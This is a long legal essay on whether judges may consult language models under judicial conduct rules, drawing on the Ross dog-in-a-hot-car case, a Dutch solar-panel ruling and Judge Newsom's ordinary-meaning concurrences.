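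As his main evidence, Scher writes that general models are not trained on the case law in subscription databases and may miss recent cases because companies retrain them only from time to time. The point about recent cases was already out of date for some products when he published it. Earlier in the article, he explains that he tested the older GPT-4 Turbo because the newer GPT-4o could browse the web and might have found the rulings he was using in the test. In 2026, many chatbots can search for a decision issued last week.

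A general chatbot usually cannot read Westlaw's editorial notes, including the warnings that a later court has overruled a case. Scher drew this contrast from a page by LexisNexis, which sells a legal AI tool that competes with ChatGPT, so the page deserves some caution. His claim is also limited to "non-legal" tools, so it does not apply to a model that runs inside a subscription database like Westlaw.

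Access to current law does not make something an expert. A law library contains nearly everything an expert has read, and nobody would notify the parties before consulting it. If the test is the quality of the legal analysis, models will meet it on more and more questions, and objections based on their ignorance will weaken. The rule's wording is a more lasting obstacle. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules*, which follow the Model Code here, require notice of "the person to be consulted". A court that lets a model qualify as an expert would have to read "person" generously, and it could hardly then read "other persons" strictly when deciding whether the model's answer is a communication.

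Suppose a court accepted the model anyway. A judge is hearing a dispute over whether a tenant's text message counts as written notice to end a lease. She tells the parties that she plans to ask a named version of a model, with web search, how courts in the state have treated text messages. She attaches her prompt and gives them a week to object. After consulting the model, she files the complete exchange, including any follow-up questions, and gives them another week to respond.

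This would let the parties test the advice in ways they rarely can with a human expert. They could run the same prompt several times, or change the wording so that the landlord is asking instead of the tenant, and show the judge whether the answer changes. They would need to know the exact product and settings, because another version might behave differently. But the procedure takes two weeks, and by then the judge could have asked the lawyers to brief the question. The commentary to Florida's code similarly recommends inviting human experts to file a brief as a friend of the court.

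Some states have a lighter procedure. *Ohio Jud. Cond. R. 2.9* rejects advance notice as "unworkable in many situations" and has judges notify the parties after receiving the advice. The code published by the Florida Judicial Qualifications Commission requires notice of the person consulted and the substance of the advice, but does not explicitly require that notice to come first. These versions suit a language model better, since a judge could ask her question in the evening and send the parties the exchange in the morning. However, the parties would lose the chance to object to the model before she had read its answer.

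The expert must also be disinterested. The company that sells a language model may have a stake in a lawsuit, even though the model itself does not. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has been defending a copyright case brought by music publishers. If the judge in that case asked Claude how copyright law applies to training a model, the publishers would object even if the answer was balanced, just as they would object to a law professor on Anthropic's payroll. In a custody dispute, the company's interests would normally be irrelevant.

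Some cases fall between these extremes because the vendor is not a party but would benefit from a particular rule. A ruling on whether a software company is liable for its product's mistakes could affect every AI vendor, including the one whose model the judge is using. Courts would probably have to assess such interests case by case, as they do with human experts. The parties cannot object unless they know which companies are involved, and the name on the screen may not identify them all. The tool that two California courts are testing combines models from three companies, so a proper notice would have to name all three and the firm that sells the tool.

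Illinois judges cannot use this procedure because the state's drafters left out the exception for legal experts and marked its place in the rule "Reserved". The IARDC, the state's agency for lawyer discipline, tells judges in *Thinking About Using Generative AI?* that the Code of Judicial Conduct "applies fully" to AI, but Illinois judges still do not know whether a model's answer is a communication. If it is, a judge could not rely on an expert exception even after notifying the parties, and would need another that fits, such as the exception for court staff.

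## Can a model be treated like a law clerk?

Rule 2.9(A)(3) makes an exception for judges' private discussions with court staff. It mostly covers law clerks, often recent law graduates, who research the law, summarise the papers and write first drafts. Judges now ask language models to do the same things, so if a model's answer counts as a communication, this exception looks like the obvious way to permit it. It requires the judge to try to avoid facts outside the record and, in the words of Missouri's *Ex Parte Communications*, not to "abrogate the responsibility personally to decide the matter".

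A model does not fit the exception's wording. California's judicial code, *Cal. R. Ct. Canon 3*, lists who counts as court personnel: bailiffs, court reporters, student externs, research attorneys, courtroom clerks and other court employees. It leaves out people the court appoints to a role in a case and employees of other agencies, such as probation officers. Everyone on the list works inside the court, and being useful to the judge is not enough. In *AI and the Courts*, Lebovits (2026) finds that New York's version, which binds him as a judge, does not "naturally" classify an AI tool as court personnel.

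Not every court employee may advise a judge privately about a case. Under the Massachusetts rule, *Ex Parte Communications*, a judge who consults a probation officer or housing specialist about a case must normally do so with the parties present, presumably because these employees bring their own knowledge to the case and the parties should be able to respond to it. The judge may ask privately what programmes exist, but not whether one would suit a particular party. A model's answer about a case may likewise include information from outside the record, since its training text contains a great deal of it.

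### The comparison in West Virginia and Michigan

Ethics bodies compare models with clerks anyway. The main source is the West Virginia opinion, issued in October 2023 by the state's Judicial Investigation Commission, which handles complaints against judges. Browning recounts that it told judges to "think of AI as a law clerk". The opinion allows judges to use AI for research but bans using it to reach a conclusion on the outcome, with the word "NEVER" in capitals, according to Gray (2024), who summarised the opinion for the National Center for State Courts. It calls drafting "a gray area" and advises "extreme caution". The judge must choose the result first, tell the program what it is, and then check the draft for errors and outdated law. The commission thinks "AI made me do it" is no better an excuse for a bad ruling than "the law clerk made me do it".

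Comparing a model to a law clerk is popular because judges already know how to supervise clerks. The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board tells judges to verify AI work much as they would the work of a clerk or paralegal. A judge can follow that advice without knowing much about how a model works.

But this advice is about checking a model's work, and it doesn't settle whether a judge may consult the model privately. A judge should also check what a friend tells her over the telephone, but checking doesn't make the call proper. The index of the West Virginia Judicial Investigation Commission's *Advisory Opinions* lists the opinion under the rules on public confidence, impartiality, outside influences, competence and the duty to hear assigned cases, but not under Rule 2.9 or under Rule 2.12, which covers supervising staff. West Virginia's judges therefore know that they are as responsible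 for a model's work as for a clerk's, but they don't know whether the staff exception covers consulting a model.

The commission's ban on AI deciding outcomes needs a better reason than the one it gives, which Gray quotes as "perceived bias that may be built into the program". Bias is also a reason to distrust research done by AI, which the commission permits, and if tests showed that some model was less biased than most judges, this reason would no longer support the ban. Marchant (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Judges, and Legal Ethics*, opposed using AI for decisions and final drafts because of its limitations at the time, but models have improved a great deal since. The duty to decide personally is a firmer basis for the ban because it does not depend on how good the adviser is. A newly appointed trial judge is not allowed to hand a case over to a retired chief justice, even one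 who might well decide it better.

The State Bar of Michigan's *JI-155* (2023), issued two weeks later, doesn't use the clerk comparison. It is mainly about competence, and it also covers older tools, such as the risk scores some judges consult when setting bail. It tells judges to distinguish between "using an AI application to decide and using AI to inform a ...". This permits more than West Virginia's ban, since a recommendation that a judge considers and rejects has only informed her. The bar doesn't explain how to tell the two apart, but it urges courts to put their analysis on the record. This helps only partly, because a judge could write the same reasons whether she reached the result herself or took it from a program.

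### Supervision, confidentiality and conflicts

Under Rule 2.12, a judge must require staff, including clerks, and "others subject to the judge's direction and control" to act consistently with her own duties. A comment in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supervisory Duties* (2011) adds that she may not direct them to do anything for her that the code forbids her to do herself. So if a judge may not ask a model about a party's past, she may not have her clerk ask it either.

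A model could conceivably be one of the "others" in Rule 2.12, since a judge directs it with every prompt. The National Center for State Courts similarly suggests that lawyers, who must supervise their nonlawyer assistants, might have to count AI among them. But its advice to judges on Rule 2.12 covers only staff who use AI. Extending the rule to models would give a judge another duty without giving her permission to consult a model. Supervising a model would also be odd because, unlike a clerk, it has no career to protect. A judge learns over a year what a clerk is good at, but the company may replace a model with a version whose weaknesses she has not yet discovered.

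For now, supervision mostly means watching the people who use the models. An intern's research with ChatGPT led to a flawed ruling from Judge Julien Neals's chambers in New Jersey. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, Judge Goddard, who uses AI even for initial drafts of orders, warns that externs who learned to write with it "may come into your chambers thinking that's fine", and she has written guidelines for her chambers. In *Chambers Guidance*, prepared with Lynne Liberato for a Texas appeals court, Ball (2025) recommends that staff disclose when they used a model for a draft or summary and keep the prompts and replies.

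Clerks see sealed evidence and draft rulings, and have to keep them secret. West Virginia's commission was especially worried about juvenile, abuse and neglect cases, in which a judge who typed details into an open chatbot could expose a child. Private court accounts have removed much of this risk. New York's judges use Microsoft's Copilot Chat through such an account, and Lebovits explains that Microsoft does not train its underlying models on their prompts. But the system keeps a log, which court administrators can retrieve for audits or disciplinary inquiries. This makes the model less private than a clerk, since a conversation with a clerk normally leaves no transcript, but the log would be useful if a party later alleged that the judge had let the model decide the case.

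Conflicts of interest are easier to manage with clerks than with models. If a clerk's sister works for one of the parties, another clerk can take the case, but a court may have approved only one company's AI products. As of May 2026, the general-purpose AI tools available to New York judges all came from Microsoft, so a judge hearing a suit against Microsoft would have no approved alternative and should probably handle the case without such tools.

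### Questioning the adviser, and sharing it

If a memo leaves out an affidavit, the judge can ask the clerk whether he missed it or thought it irrelevant. Marchant describes machine-learning systems as black boxes that cannot explain their decisions. Current chatbots will explain any answer on request, but the explanation is also generated text and may not reflect how the program arrived at the answer. This matters less for a legal argument, because the judge can read the cases and contract clauses it relies on and see whether it works. It matters more for a bare assessment, such as that a witness seems unreliable, because the judge has little to check. The Pennsylvania board says that AI should not replace a judge's discernment about credibility.

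The State Bar of Michigan also objects that a litigant "cannot question the algorithms". This is a weaker objection, since litigants cannot question clerks either.

A more important difference is the number of judges who share an adviser. A clerk who dislikes landlords might influence a few dozen cases, and clerks in other chambers may lean the other way. According to Lebovits, the entire federal judiciary has had the version of Westlaw that includes the AI assistant CoCounsel since April 2025, and judges from forty-seven states have it too. Any slant in such a tool could recur wherever judges relied on it. An article in Lawfare objects that using models as arbiters of meaning gives influence over rulings to companies with "incentives to manipulate judicial outcomes". A company could also slant rulings unintentionally by training its model badly.

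Appeals could also be weakened if trial and appellate judges consult the same model. Rule 2.9 stops a trial judge from discussing a case with a judge who could hear the appeal, which helps keep the appeal independent. A clerk would not normally work on the same case at both levels, but judges at both levels could easily use the same model. Even if nothing carried over between conversations, the model might misread the same precedent both times.

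### Clerks make mistakes too

Defenders of AI reply that critics compare it with an ideal clerk. Lebovits points out that judges have long relied on court attorneys, clerks and interns for first drafts, and that those writers sometimes err. Clerks also have political views, and a judgment seldom reveals which clerk worked on it or what he contributed. If a litigant has no right to see a clerk's summary of the briefs, it is not obvious why she should have a right to see one by a model.

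This is a good answer to anyone who would ban models just because they make mistakes or have a slant. It is a weaker argument for bringing models under the staff exception, which doesn't assume that clerks are right. Clerks get more freedom than outside experts because the court chose them, can dismiss them and can keep them off a case.

Anyone who wants judges to have the same freedom to consult a model should therefore have to show that the court has comparable control over it. Such control might include a private account, a fixed version, a log of prompts and published tests. A court with all of these would have a fair case for amending the exception to cover the tool. Without an amendment, reading "court staff" to include a program is strained.

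### One dispute, three requests

The duty to decide personally applies no matter who or what helps the judge, so it carries over from clerks to models better than the exception does. Suppose a roofer sues a homeowner for the last $18,000 of his price. She says the roof leaks. He replies that the contract gave her thirty days to complain and she took fifty. On the ninth page of her brief, she argues that he waived the deadline by coming back afterwards and promising a repair.

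If the judge asks a model to summarise the briefs, she has delegated some of the reading but none of the deciding, and the summary should contain nothing from outside the record. Clerks routinely write such summaries, and Ball includes them among the suitable uses. But the summary might leave out page nine, and then the judge, though still deciding personally, would be deciding a weaker case than the homeowner had made. She can avoid this by asking for page references and reading the summary alongside the briefs. Reading only the summary would be just as risky if a clerk had written it.

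Now suppose she has read everything, decided that the roofer waived the deadline, and asked the model to draft her reasons. West Virginia's commission recommends this sequence. The draft explains the waiver well, but it adds that the homeowner was a credible witness and that thirty-day limits like this one are unenforceable. The judge had decided neither point. If she signs the draft, an appeals court may defer to a credibility finding that nobody made, and lawyers in other cases may cite a rule that no judge has thought through. So the duty must cover the reasons as well as the result. Lebovits says that judges may delegate "drafting, but never judgment", and must approve every aspect of an opinion, down to the punctuation.

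*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) objects more broadly that a legitimate act of legal interpretation requires more than words on a page, and that supporters of language models have no plausible account of what else it requires. The clerk comparison supplies an answer for a draft like this one. A clerk's draft becomes a judgment when the judge has tested it and made it her own, and she can do the same with a model's draft.

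Giving the program the result in advance has a drawback, though, because judges sometimes discover while writing that their reasons do not hold up. A good clerk drafting for the judge might report that the waiver argument fails, but a model told to justify a result will often do so anyway. Lebovits warns that these tools can reinforce a user's biases. Richard Re, a law professor whom Browning quotes, is more hopeful. He thinks a judge could have AI suggest counterarguments and flag problems in a draft, much as an "intrepid clerk" might. But the judge has to ask for this. She could give the model her grounds as well as her result, delete anything it adds, and then ask separately for the roofer's best case.

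She might instead ask the model who should win before she has made up her mind. Here the clerk comparison works against West Virginia's ban, because judges often ask clerks the same question. Clerks' memos may recommend a result, and few people think that a judge who reads one has stopped deciding. If so, reading a model's recommendation cannot automatically breach the duty either. Lebovits thinks a judge breaches the duty when AI substitutes for her independent evaluation of the record and the law, which seems the better reading of the rule. On that reading, a judge can consult the recommendation if she works through the waiver question herself, but not if she only checks it for obvious mistakes and signs.

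Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these happened, and the judge may not be sure herself. Finding out how much judges defer to such advice would take experiments. The line is also hard to define in a written rule. Ball's guidance lets staff use a model to compare the strength of the parties' arguments but not to weigh precedent, and in most appeals it is difficult to do one without the other. West Virginia's ban is cruder than the duty to decide personally, but it is easier to follow. The judge can still get help under the ban by writing down a provisional answer and then asking for the strongest argument against it. If the reply mentions page nine, she can reread that page before she signs.

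## May a judge ask a model about facts?

Rule 2.9 is much stricter about facts than about law. In the American Bar Association's published wording, paragraph (C) bars a judge from investigating facts independently and allows the judge to consider only "the evidence presented and any facts that may properly be judicially ...". The argument over whether a model's answer is a "communication" hardly matters here, because a judge can investigate without communicating with anybody, for instance by driving past the scene of an accident. A judge who asks a model how the accident probably happened is also investigating, even if the model is only software.

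The ban used to be in the commentary to the association's code. The American Judicature Society (2012) reports that in 2007 the association moved it into the rule itself and added a comment extending it to information in "all mediums, including electronic". That wording easily covers a chatbot, though the drafters probably had search engines in mind.

Ten years later, the association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 478, which gives judges nonbinding guidance on how the ban applies online. The committee concluded that judges may not research adjudicative facts on the internet unless those facts are subject to judicial notice, according to ABA Journal's *Opinion warns against judges doing online research on facts related to cases*. Judges may still look up cases that neither side cited, as ABA Journal's *May judges search the internet for facts?* explains. They may not avoid the ban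 by having a clerk or an intern do the search, the ABA Journal reports, so using a program should not avoid it either.

The committee offered four guidelines. The first, as summarised in American Inns of Court's *ABA Issues Opinion on Judges’ Use of Internet for Factual Research*, is to work out whether the judge needs the information to decide the case. If she does, it should normally come from the parties. The second is that a judge should not go looking for adjudicative facts to confirm or discredit testimony, or to fill a gap in it. Suppose a witness says that a street was already dark at six o'clock, and the judge doubts it. She may not ask a model whether the street lamps were working, but she can probably look up when the sun set, because a court can take judicial notice of that.

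### Can a model's answer support judicial notice?

Under Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may take judicial notice of an adjudicative fact only if nobody could reasonably dispute it, either because people in the court's district generally know it or because the court can determine it accurately and readily from sources "whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned". A party who asks in time has a right to be heard on whether the court should notice the fact, even if the court has already done so. That right matters because the jury in a civil trial must accept a noticed fact as conclusive. States have their own versions of the rule, and Formal Opinion 478 leaves judicial notice to each jurisdiction's law of evidence, according to beSpacific's *ABA issues ethical guidance on when judges should use the internet*.

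A model's answer is poor evidence that a fact meets the first test, because models can answer many questions that most people cannot. Judge Deahl, who dissented in *Ross v. United States* (District of Columbia Court of Appeals, 2025), illustrated this by asking ChatGPT for the forty-first element in the periodic table. It correctly answered niobium, which very few people in Washington could have told him.

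The second test is about accuracy. When a model lacks a fact, its answer may indicate this or may be a guess, and a guess can be worded as confidently as a correct answer. The risk to a judge therefore depends partly on how often the model guesses.

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses wrongly on 60% of the remaining 30, which gives 18 wrong answers, and responds "I don't know" to the other 12. The second guesses wrongly on only 10% of the remaining 30, which gives three wrong answers. A judge using the second model would seldom receive a wrong guess, but many judges can use only the product their court has bought.

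Even a model that never guessed would be an awkward source for judicial notice. The trial judge in *Ross* took notice of a National Weather Service printout of the temperature in Washington on a particular day. Anyone who opens that record sees the same number and knows who measured it. A model's answer can change with the wording of the prompt and may not include a source. If a judge uses a model to find the weather record, then opens the record and tells the parties she means to rely on it, she is taking notice of the record rather than the model's answer.

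### The solar panels in Gelderland

A judge in the Dutch province of Gelderland relied on ChatGPT much more directly in a judgment of 7 June 2024 (ECLI:NL:RBGEL:2024:3636). A homeowner had added a floor to his house that shaded his neighbour's solar panels, and the neighbour wanted compensation. The neighbour said the panels had become 77% less profitable (van Duin and Rietveld, 2025, *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter*). The parties had not given the judge enough information to calculate the loss exactly, so the judge estimated it, as Article 6:97 of the Dutch Civil Code allows (FLIB, *Judge uses ChatGPT*).

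In the translation Jacobs gives in *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT as information source for verdict*, the judge estimated "partly on the basis of ChatGPT" that panels from 2009 last between 25 and 30 years, and settled on 27.5. ChatGPT also helped the judge set the average price of electricity and find that some damaged insulation was no longer usable.

The price of electricity is the easiest of these to defend, since a court could have found it in official statistics, but ChatGPT was a bad substitute for them. FLIB, a Dutch law firm, points out that on some subscriptions ChatGPT's answers drew only on sources up to 2021. European electricity prices rose sharply in 2022, so a judge who asked such a version for the current price could easily have received an old one. The finding about the insulation is the hardest to defend, because whether the material was still usable depended on its condition,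 which ChatGPT could not inspect.

The lifespan is a general fact, but experts dispute it. Jacobs reports that their estimates run from 25 to 40 years. The judge took the midpoint of ChatGPT's range, which is five years less than the experts' midpoint of 32.5 years.

Those five years would raise or lower the neighbour's future loss by 42%, assuming he lost the same amount each year. Counting from the start of 2009, panels that last 27.5 years would work until the middle of 2036, twelve years after the judgment. Panels that last 32.5 years would work for seventeen years after it, and panels that last 22.5 years for only seven. For every €100 of yearly loss, compensation would rise or fall by €500, before any reduction for receiving the money early. Losses from before the judgment would stay the same, so the total would change by less than 42%.

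A court spokesperson told reporters that ChatGPT was one source among others and "not the deciding factor in dismissing the case", as Jacobs quotes it. This is only a partial defence. The judge had no need to estimate the lifespan if the claim failed for some other reason, and any error in the estimate would have made an award for future output wrong too.

The Dutch Supreme Court already requires judges who estimate damages to give the parties enough opportunity to comment on the information they use. FLIB reports that most legal experts would apply this rule to ChatGPT as well. On that view, the judge could have sent the neighbours ChatGPT's answer and asked for their comments.

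Van Duin and Rietveld think this would not have been enough. They agree with another Dutch commentator, Ernste, that the lifespan of solar panels is not a generally known fact. But they reject Ernste's view that ChatGPT's output is on the same footing as information from newspapers, books or Google Maps, because a reader can check a newspaper, while the model's figure cannot be traced to any source. The parties would be asked to comment on what is in effect an arbitrary amount. Van Duin and Rietveld also argue that a Dutch judge's wide freedom to estimate damages is for dealing with uncertainty and does not extend to finding the underlying facts.

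Critics are right that the figure of 27.5 years had no visible basis, but they underrate how much a hearing could have helped. The owner of the panels could have contradicted the figure without knowing where it came from, by producing the manufacturer's data sheet or an installer's letter about panels of that age. The better objection is that he would have been arguing against a number that his opponent never put forward and that the judge had already half accepted. The judge could have avoided this by asking both neighbours for evidence of the lifespan without naming a figure.

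Van Duin and Rietveld go further and call language models unsuitable in principle for judicial fact-finding, even when the models display their sources. That seems too strong if it includes using a model to find a data sheet, which the judge then reads and shows to the parties. Their criticism does fairly describe what happened in Gelderland.

### A dog in a hot car

The judges in *Ross* disagreed about what counts as common knowledge. On 4 September 2023, when the temperature in Washington reached 98°F (37°C), Niya Ross left her dog Cinnamon in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes, with all four windows open three to five inches. A passer-by heard barking and called for help, and firefighters freed the dog more than half an hour before Ross came back. An animal control officer testified that Cinnamon "looked fine", but that a longer stay "could definitely have been fatal". The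 prosecution did not prove how hot the car was inside. The trial judge convicted Ross of animal cruelty, saying that nobody needs an expert to conclude that a dog in those conditions lacks protection from the weather.

The District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed the conviction by two votes to one. Judge Shanker wrote for the majority that factfinders may use common sense to interpret evidence, but not in place of it. The car seemed to be in the shade, the windows were open, and the dog had shown no symptoms of heat distress. He relied on *Long*, an earlier case in which the court held that a jury could not simply infer that a working ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000.

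Deahl thought the evidence was ample and that common sense supported it. To check his common sense, he asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for that long at that temperature with the windows down a few inches. ChatGPT said this was "very harmful". Three of his clerks asked the same question and got slightly different answers, all beginning with "Yes". He then asked about the facts of *Jordan*, a 1970 case in which the court had overturned a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for about five hours at 25°F (−4°C). ChatGPT said the answer depended on factors including the dog's health and coat. Deahl thought the two answers matched his own view of the two cases.

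The majority responded by asking ChatGPT about the Dodge. ChatGPT estimated that the car had been worth between $3,000 and $5,000, well above the $1,000 that the court had refused to let a jury infer. The majority read this answer as about as certain as the one about the dog, even though the court had held the point unproven. Deahl asked again, adding the words "beyond a reasonable doubt", and this time the answer was that the car's value depended on its mileage, condition and other things. When he added the same words to the question about the dog, the answer was still yes.

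Deahl has the stronger argument in this exchange, but his method is weak. His first prompt did not mention shade, which he believed was slight but which was one of the majority's main reasons for doubt. The prompt therefore assumed his side of a disputed point without indicating that it was disputed. The later prompts are more worrying, because a judge who asks whether something is true "beyond a reasonable doubt" is asking the model to apply the standard of proof, which is very close to asking for a verdict.

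Both sides doubted that ChatGPT is a good guide to common knowledge. Deahl claimed only that a belief is more likely to be common knowledge if it is true, and much less likely if it is false. That is sensible, but it helps only as far as the model's answer is reliable. A veterinary study would be better evidence of what heat does to dogs.

Judge Howard, who agreed with the majority and wrote separately about AI, praised both of his colleagues' uses of it because neither had delegated the decision or revealed anything confidential. He discussed the Model Code's rules on impartiality, bias and competence, but not Rule 2.9. Under Formal Opinion 478, Deahl arguably investigated the facts, because he sought to confirm a fact on which Ross's guilt depended and she had no chance to answer. In his defence, the effect of heat on dogs is the sort of background knowledge that every factfinder brings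 to court, and he called his use of ChatGPT "color commentary" on a conclusion he had reached from the evidence. He also printed his main prompts and ChatGPT's replies, so readers can see what he left out.

The majority did its own outside research. It cited a government web page suggesting that air under trees can be up to 25°F cooler than air above nearby blacktop, and a kennel club's page explaining that thick fur can keep a dog cool. It took no position on whether these pages were right, and used them only to show that common sense can be mistaken.

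Judge Richard Posner did something similar in a federal appeal, *Rowe v. Gibson* (2015), when he drew on medical websites in reviving a prisoner's claim about the timing of his heartburn medicine. He said he was not taking judicial notice of the websites' contents, only using them to show that there was a real dispute to try. Judge David Hamilton, dissenting, objected to an appeals court doing its own factual research. Posner's approach at least sent the case back, so the defendants could challenge the websites. In *Ross*, nobody could challenge the extra material because the majority ordered an acquittal, although it said it had not relied on that material.

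### Background reading and legislative facts

Formal Opinion 478 lets judges use the internet for general education on subjects unrelated to a pending case, as they would use a book or a seminar. If the subject does come up in a pending case, and the information is of factual consequence to the outcome, the parties must be able to test it.

A judge preparing for a dispute like the one in Gelderland could reasonably ask a model what an inverter does, so that she can follow an engineer's testimony. She should not ask how much power a panel loses when a wall shades half of it, because the neighbours disagree about that figure. Some courts would be stricter. In *Holsclaw*, the Supreme Court of Tennessee treated even general questions about a profession as an investigation of the facts.

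A judge can easily cross this line by accident when she uses a model. Unlike a textbook chapter, a chatbot will keep answering follow-up questions, so a judge who starts with inverters may be asking about the neighbours' roof by her fourth question. An answer may also include more than she asked for. If she asks about inverters, it might add that they usually need replacing before the panels do and give a lifespan for both, and she would have learned a disputed fact without looking for it.

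Legislative facts are the least regulated. Formal Opinion 478 draws what beSpacific calls a "bright-line distinction" between researching them and investigating adjudicative facts. The distinction depends on how the court uses a fact, not how general the fact is. The lifespan of solar panels is a general fact, but the Dutch judge used it to calculate one man's loss, so an American court should treat it as adjudicative. It would be a legislative fact if a court used it to decide whether the law should protect a homeowner's sunlight at all.

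In that second case, an American judge could ask a model about solar panels without breaking Rule 2.9(C). Asking it what a word ordinarily means raises separate problems. The freedom to research legislative facts made sense when research meant reading studies and books, because a judge could usually see who had done the work and how. A model can make a confident claim about how homeowners, spouses or employers behave without providing that information. Judges can also rely on poorly supported claims without a model, as the Supreme Court did about marriage in *Hawkins*, but a model makes it quicker to do so. A judge can reduce the risk by asking for studies on both sides of the question, reading them, and inviting the parties to address any that she finds persuasive.

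### Experts, machine evidence and private questions

A federal judge who wants independent help with disputed facts can appoint an expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The judge may first order the parties to explain why she should not appoint one, and may ask them to suggest names. She must tell the expert what to do, in writing or at a conference the parties can attend. The expert must report any findings to the parties, and any party may question the expert under oath before trial, call the expert as a witness, and cross-examine the expert. This process is slow and expensive, which is probably why judges seldom use it.

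A proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness to vouch for it, if a human giving the same opinion would have to qualify as an expert. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied, as human experts' testimony already must under Rule 702. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal for public comment in August 2025. It is not in force and could not take effect before December 2027, because a new rule must go through the Supreme Court and then wait for Congress.

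Even if Rule 707 were in force, it would not cover a judge's own questions to a model, because it applies only to evidence that somebody offers to the court. Rule 706 would apply only if the judge treated the model as an appointed expert, and nobody can put a model under oath. The remaining rule, Rule 2.9(C), forbids her from asking the question but gives the parties no way to find out that she did.

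Dutch courts have been stricter about litigants' use of ChatGPT than the Gelderland judge was about his or her own. VATupdate's *Judge dismisses ChatGPT analysis as evidence of breach of contract* (2026) describes a case in which a company called UMS refused to pay another, AIH, and relied on a ChatGPT analysis to show that AIH's business plan was deficient. The judge disregarded the analysis. UMS's lawyer had not supplied the prompt or explained the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, and had admitted that the analysis was of an incomplete draft. *Eerste uitspraak Afdeling Bestuursrecht over ChatGPT*, by Barkhuysen, Zwanenburg and Hofman, reports that the Netherlands' highest general administrative court has also held that ChatGPT is not yet an alternative to an expert, though the court did not rule out its use.

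The Gelderland judgment gives neither the version of ChatGPT nor the prompts, as CMS's *Dutch lower court uses GenAI in a ruling* notes, so it would have failed the test that UMS failed. But it did mention ChatGPT, which allowed lawyers across the country to criticise the estimate. A court spokesperson said that other Dutch judges may have used ChatGPT earlier without saying so in their rulings. If any of them took a figure from it, the parties had no reason to ask where the figure came from.

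## May a judge ask a model what words mean?

Asking a language model what a word means is easier to defend under the conduct rules than asking it about the facts of a case. The meaning of a statute is a question of law, and Rule 2.9 puts no conditions on legal research. American judges often look for the ordinary meaning of a legal text, which is what its words convey to a normal reader. They have long used dictionaries for this without telling the parties which ones. If a judge may look up "landscaping" in Webster's, it is not obvious why she should be barred from asking ChatGPT what it means.

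Ordinary meaning can be seen as a fact about how people talk. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts suggesting at a hearing that the best way to settle such questions might be to poll a hundred ordinary speakers of English. On that view, the public's understanding of a word in a statute would be a legislative fact, which judges may research freely, because the court is using it to decide what the law is. An American judge normally treats the meaning of a clear contract as a question of law, but if the wording is ambiguous, what the parties meant usually becomes a question of fact, and they have to supply the evidence.

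### "Landscaping" and "physically restrained"

The best-known examples come from Judge Kevin Newsom. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether an insurer owed anything to James Snell, who had installed a ground-level trampoline in a family's garden. The family sued him after a child was injured. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define it.

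Newsom agreed with the court's ruling and wrote separately to describe how he had thought about the word "landscaping." Dictionaries had not settled its meaning for him. If landscaping had to be natural, it would exclude walkways and lights, and if it had to be decorative, it would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of a basement, which he had once done himself and had considered landscaping. Photographs of the trampoline made him doubt that it qualified, but he could not explain why.

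One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT defined it as altering the visible features of land for "aesthetic or practical purposes", with examples that included paths, fences and water features. Newsom found this sensible but worried that he liked it only because it matched his own view, so he also asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT answered yes. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, gave a broad definition that included the trampoline and a narrow one that did not, and added, "There is no right or wrong answer."

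These answers did not affect the result. Alabama law makes an insurance application part of the policy, and Snell had said on his application that he did not install playground equipment.

The Eleventh Circuit (2024) decided *United States v. Deleon* that September. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. The court's earlier decisions required it to count the threat as restraint, although Newsom thought those decisions were wrong. Dictionaries define both words, but he knew of no reputable one that defines the phrase.

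Newsom asked ChatGPT and then Claude for the phrase's ordinary meaning. Claude gave a slightly different answer when he asked again, which worried him. He therefore asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times each, each time in a new chat. The thirty answers differed in length and in their examples, but they all involved bodily contact or some physical object, such as handcuffs. Newsom called this the "common core". It matched what his colleague Robin Rosenbaum had concluded by looking up the two words separately.

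Newsom claimed only that models might be useful alongside dictionaries and the other usual tools. He wrote that he was "not, not, not" suggesting that a judge should mechanically apply a model's definition to the facts. He came to think that his general question in *Snell* was better than the one about the trampoline. The conduct rules give another reason to prefer the general question. Whether this trampoline is landscaping was the main dispute between Snell and his insurer, so asking a model that comes close to asking who should win.

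### What is the answer evidence of?

According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), supporters hope that models will be more accurate than a judge with a dictionary, more consistent, and much cheaper than the alternatives. Newsom's main argument is that models can predict how ordinary people use words because of the text they are trained on. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned from more than 400 billion words in novels, dissertations, gossip sites and comment threads.

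*Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, objects that a large sample is not necessarily a representative one. A poll of a million golfers would be a poor guide to what the country thinks about golf courses. OpenAI describes the sources of ChatGPT's training text only in general terms, so nobody outside the company can check whose English it has learned. The post instead recommends corpus linguistics, in which researchers count how people use a word in a large, documented collection of texts. Although the post is promoting a rival tool, its objection about sampling is correct.

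Newsom conceded part of this, calling it a serious concern that people in poor or rural areas may write less online. He also asked ChatGPT about "toboggan", which can mean a knitted cap in the American South and Midland. Its answer gave only the sled, while his Merriam-Webster's listed both meanings.

The model may also be drawing on the wrong part of its training data. Purushothama and colleagues suspect that asking for a definition mostly brings out what people have written about words, in dictionaries and online discussions, rather than how people use them. The answers in *Snell* fit this suspicion. Snell's brief had quoted Wikipedia's definition of landscaping, "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land". ChatGPT's definition mentions "altering the visible features of an area of land" and Bard's "modifying the visible features of an area of land". Nobody can prove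 where the programs got this wording, but Newsom may have received one party's definition back twice, slightly reworded, and taken it for new evidence.

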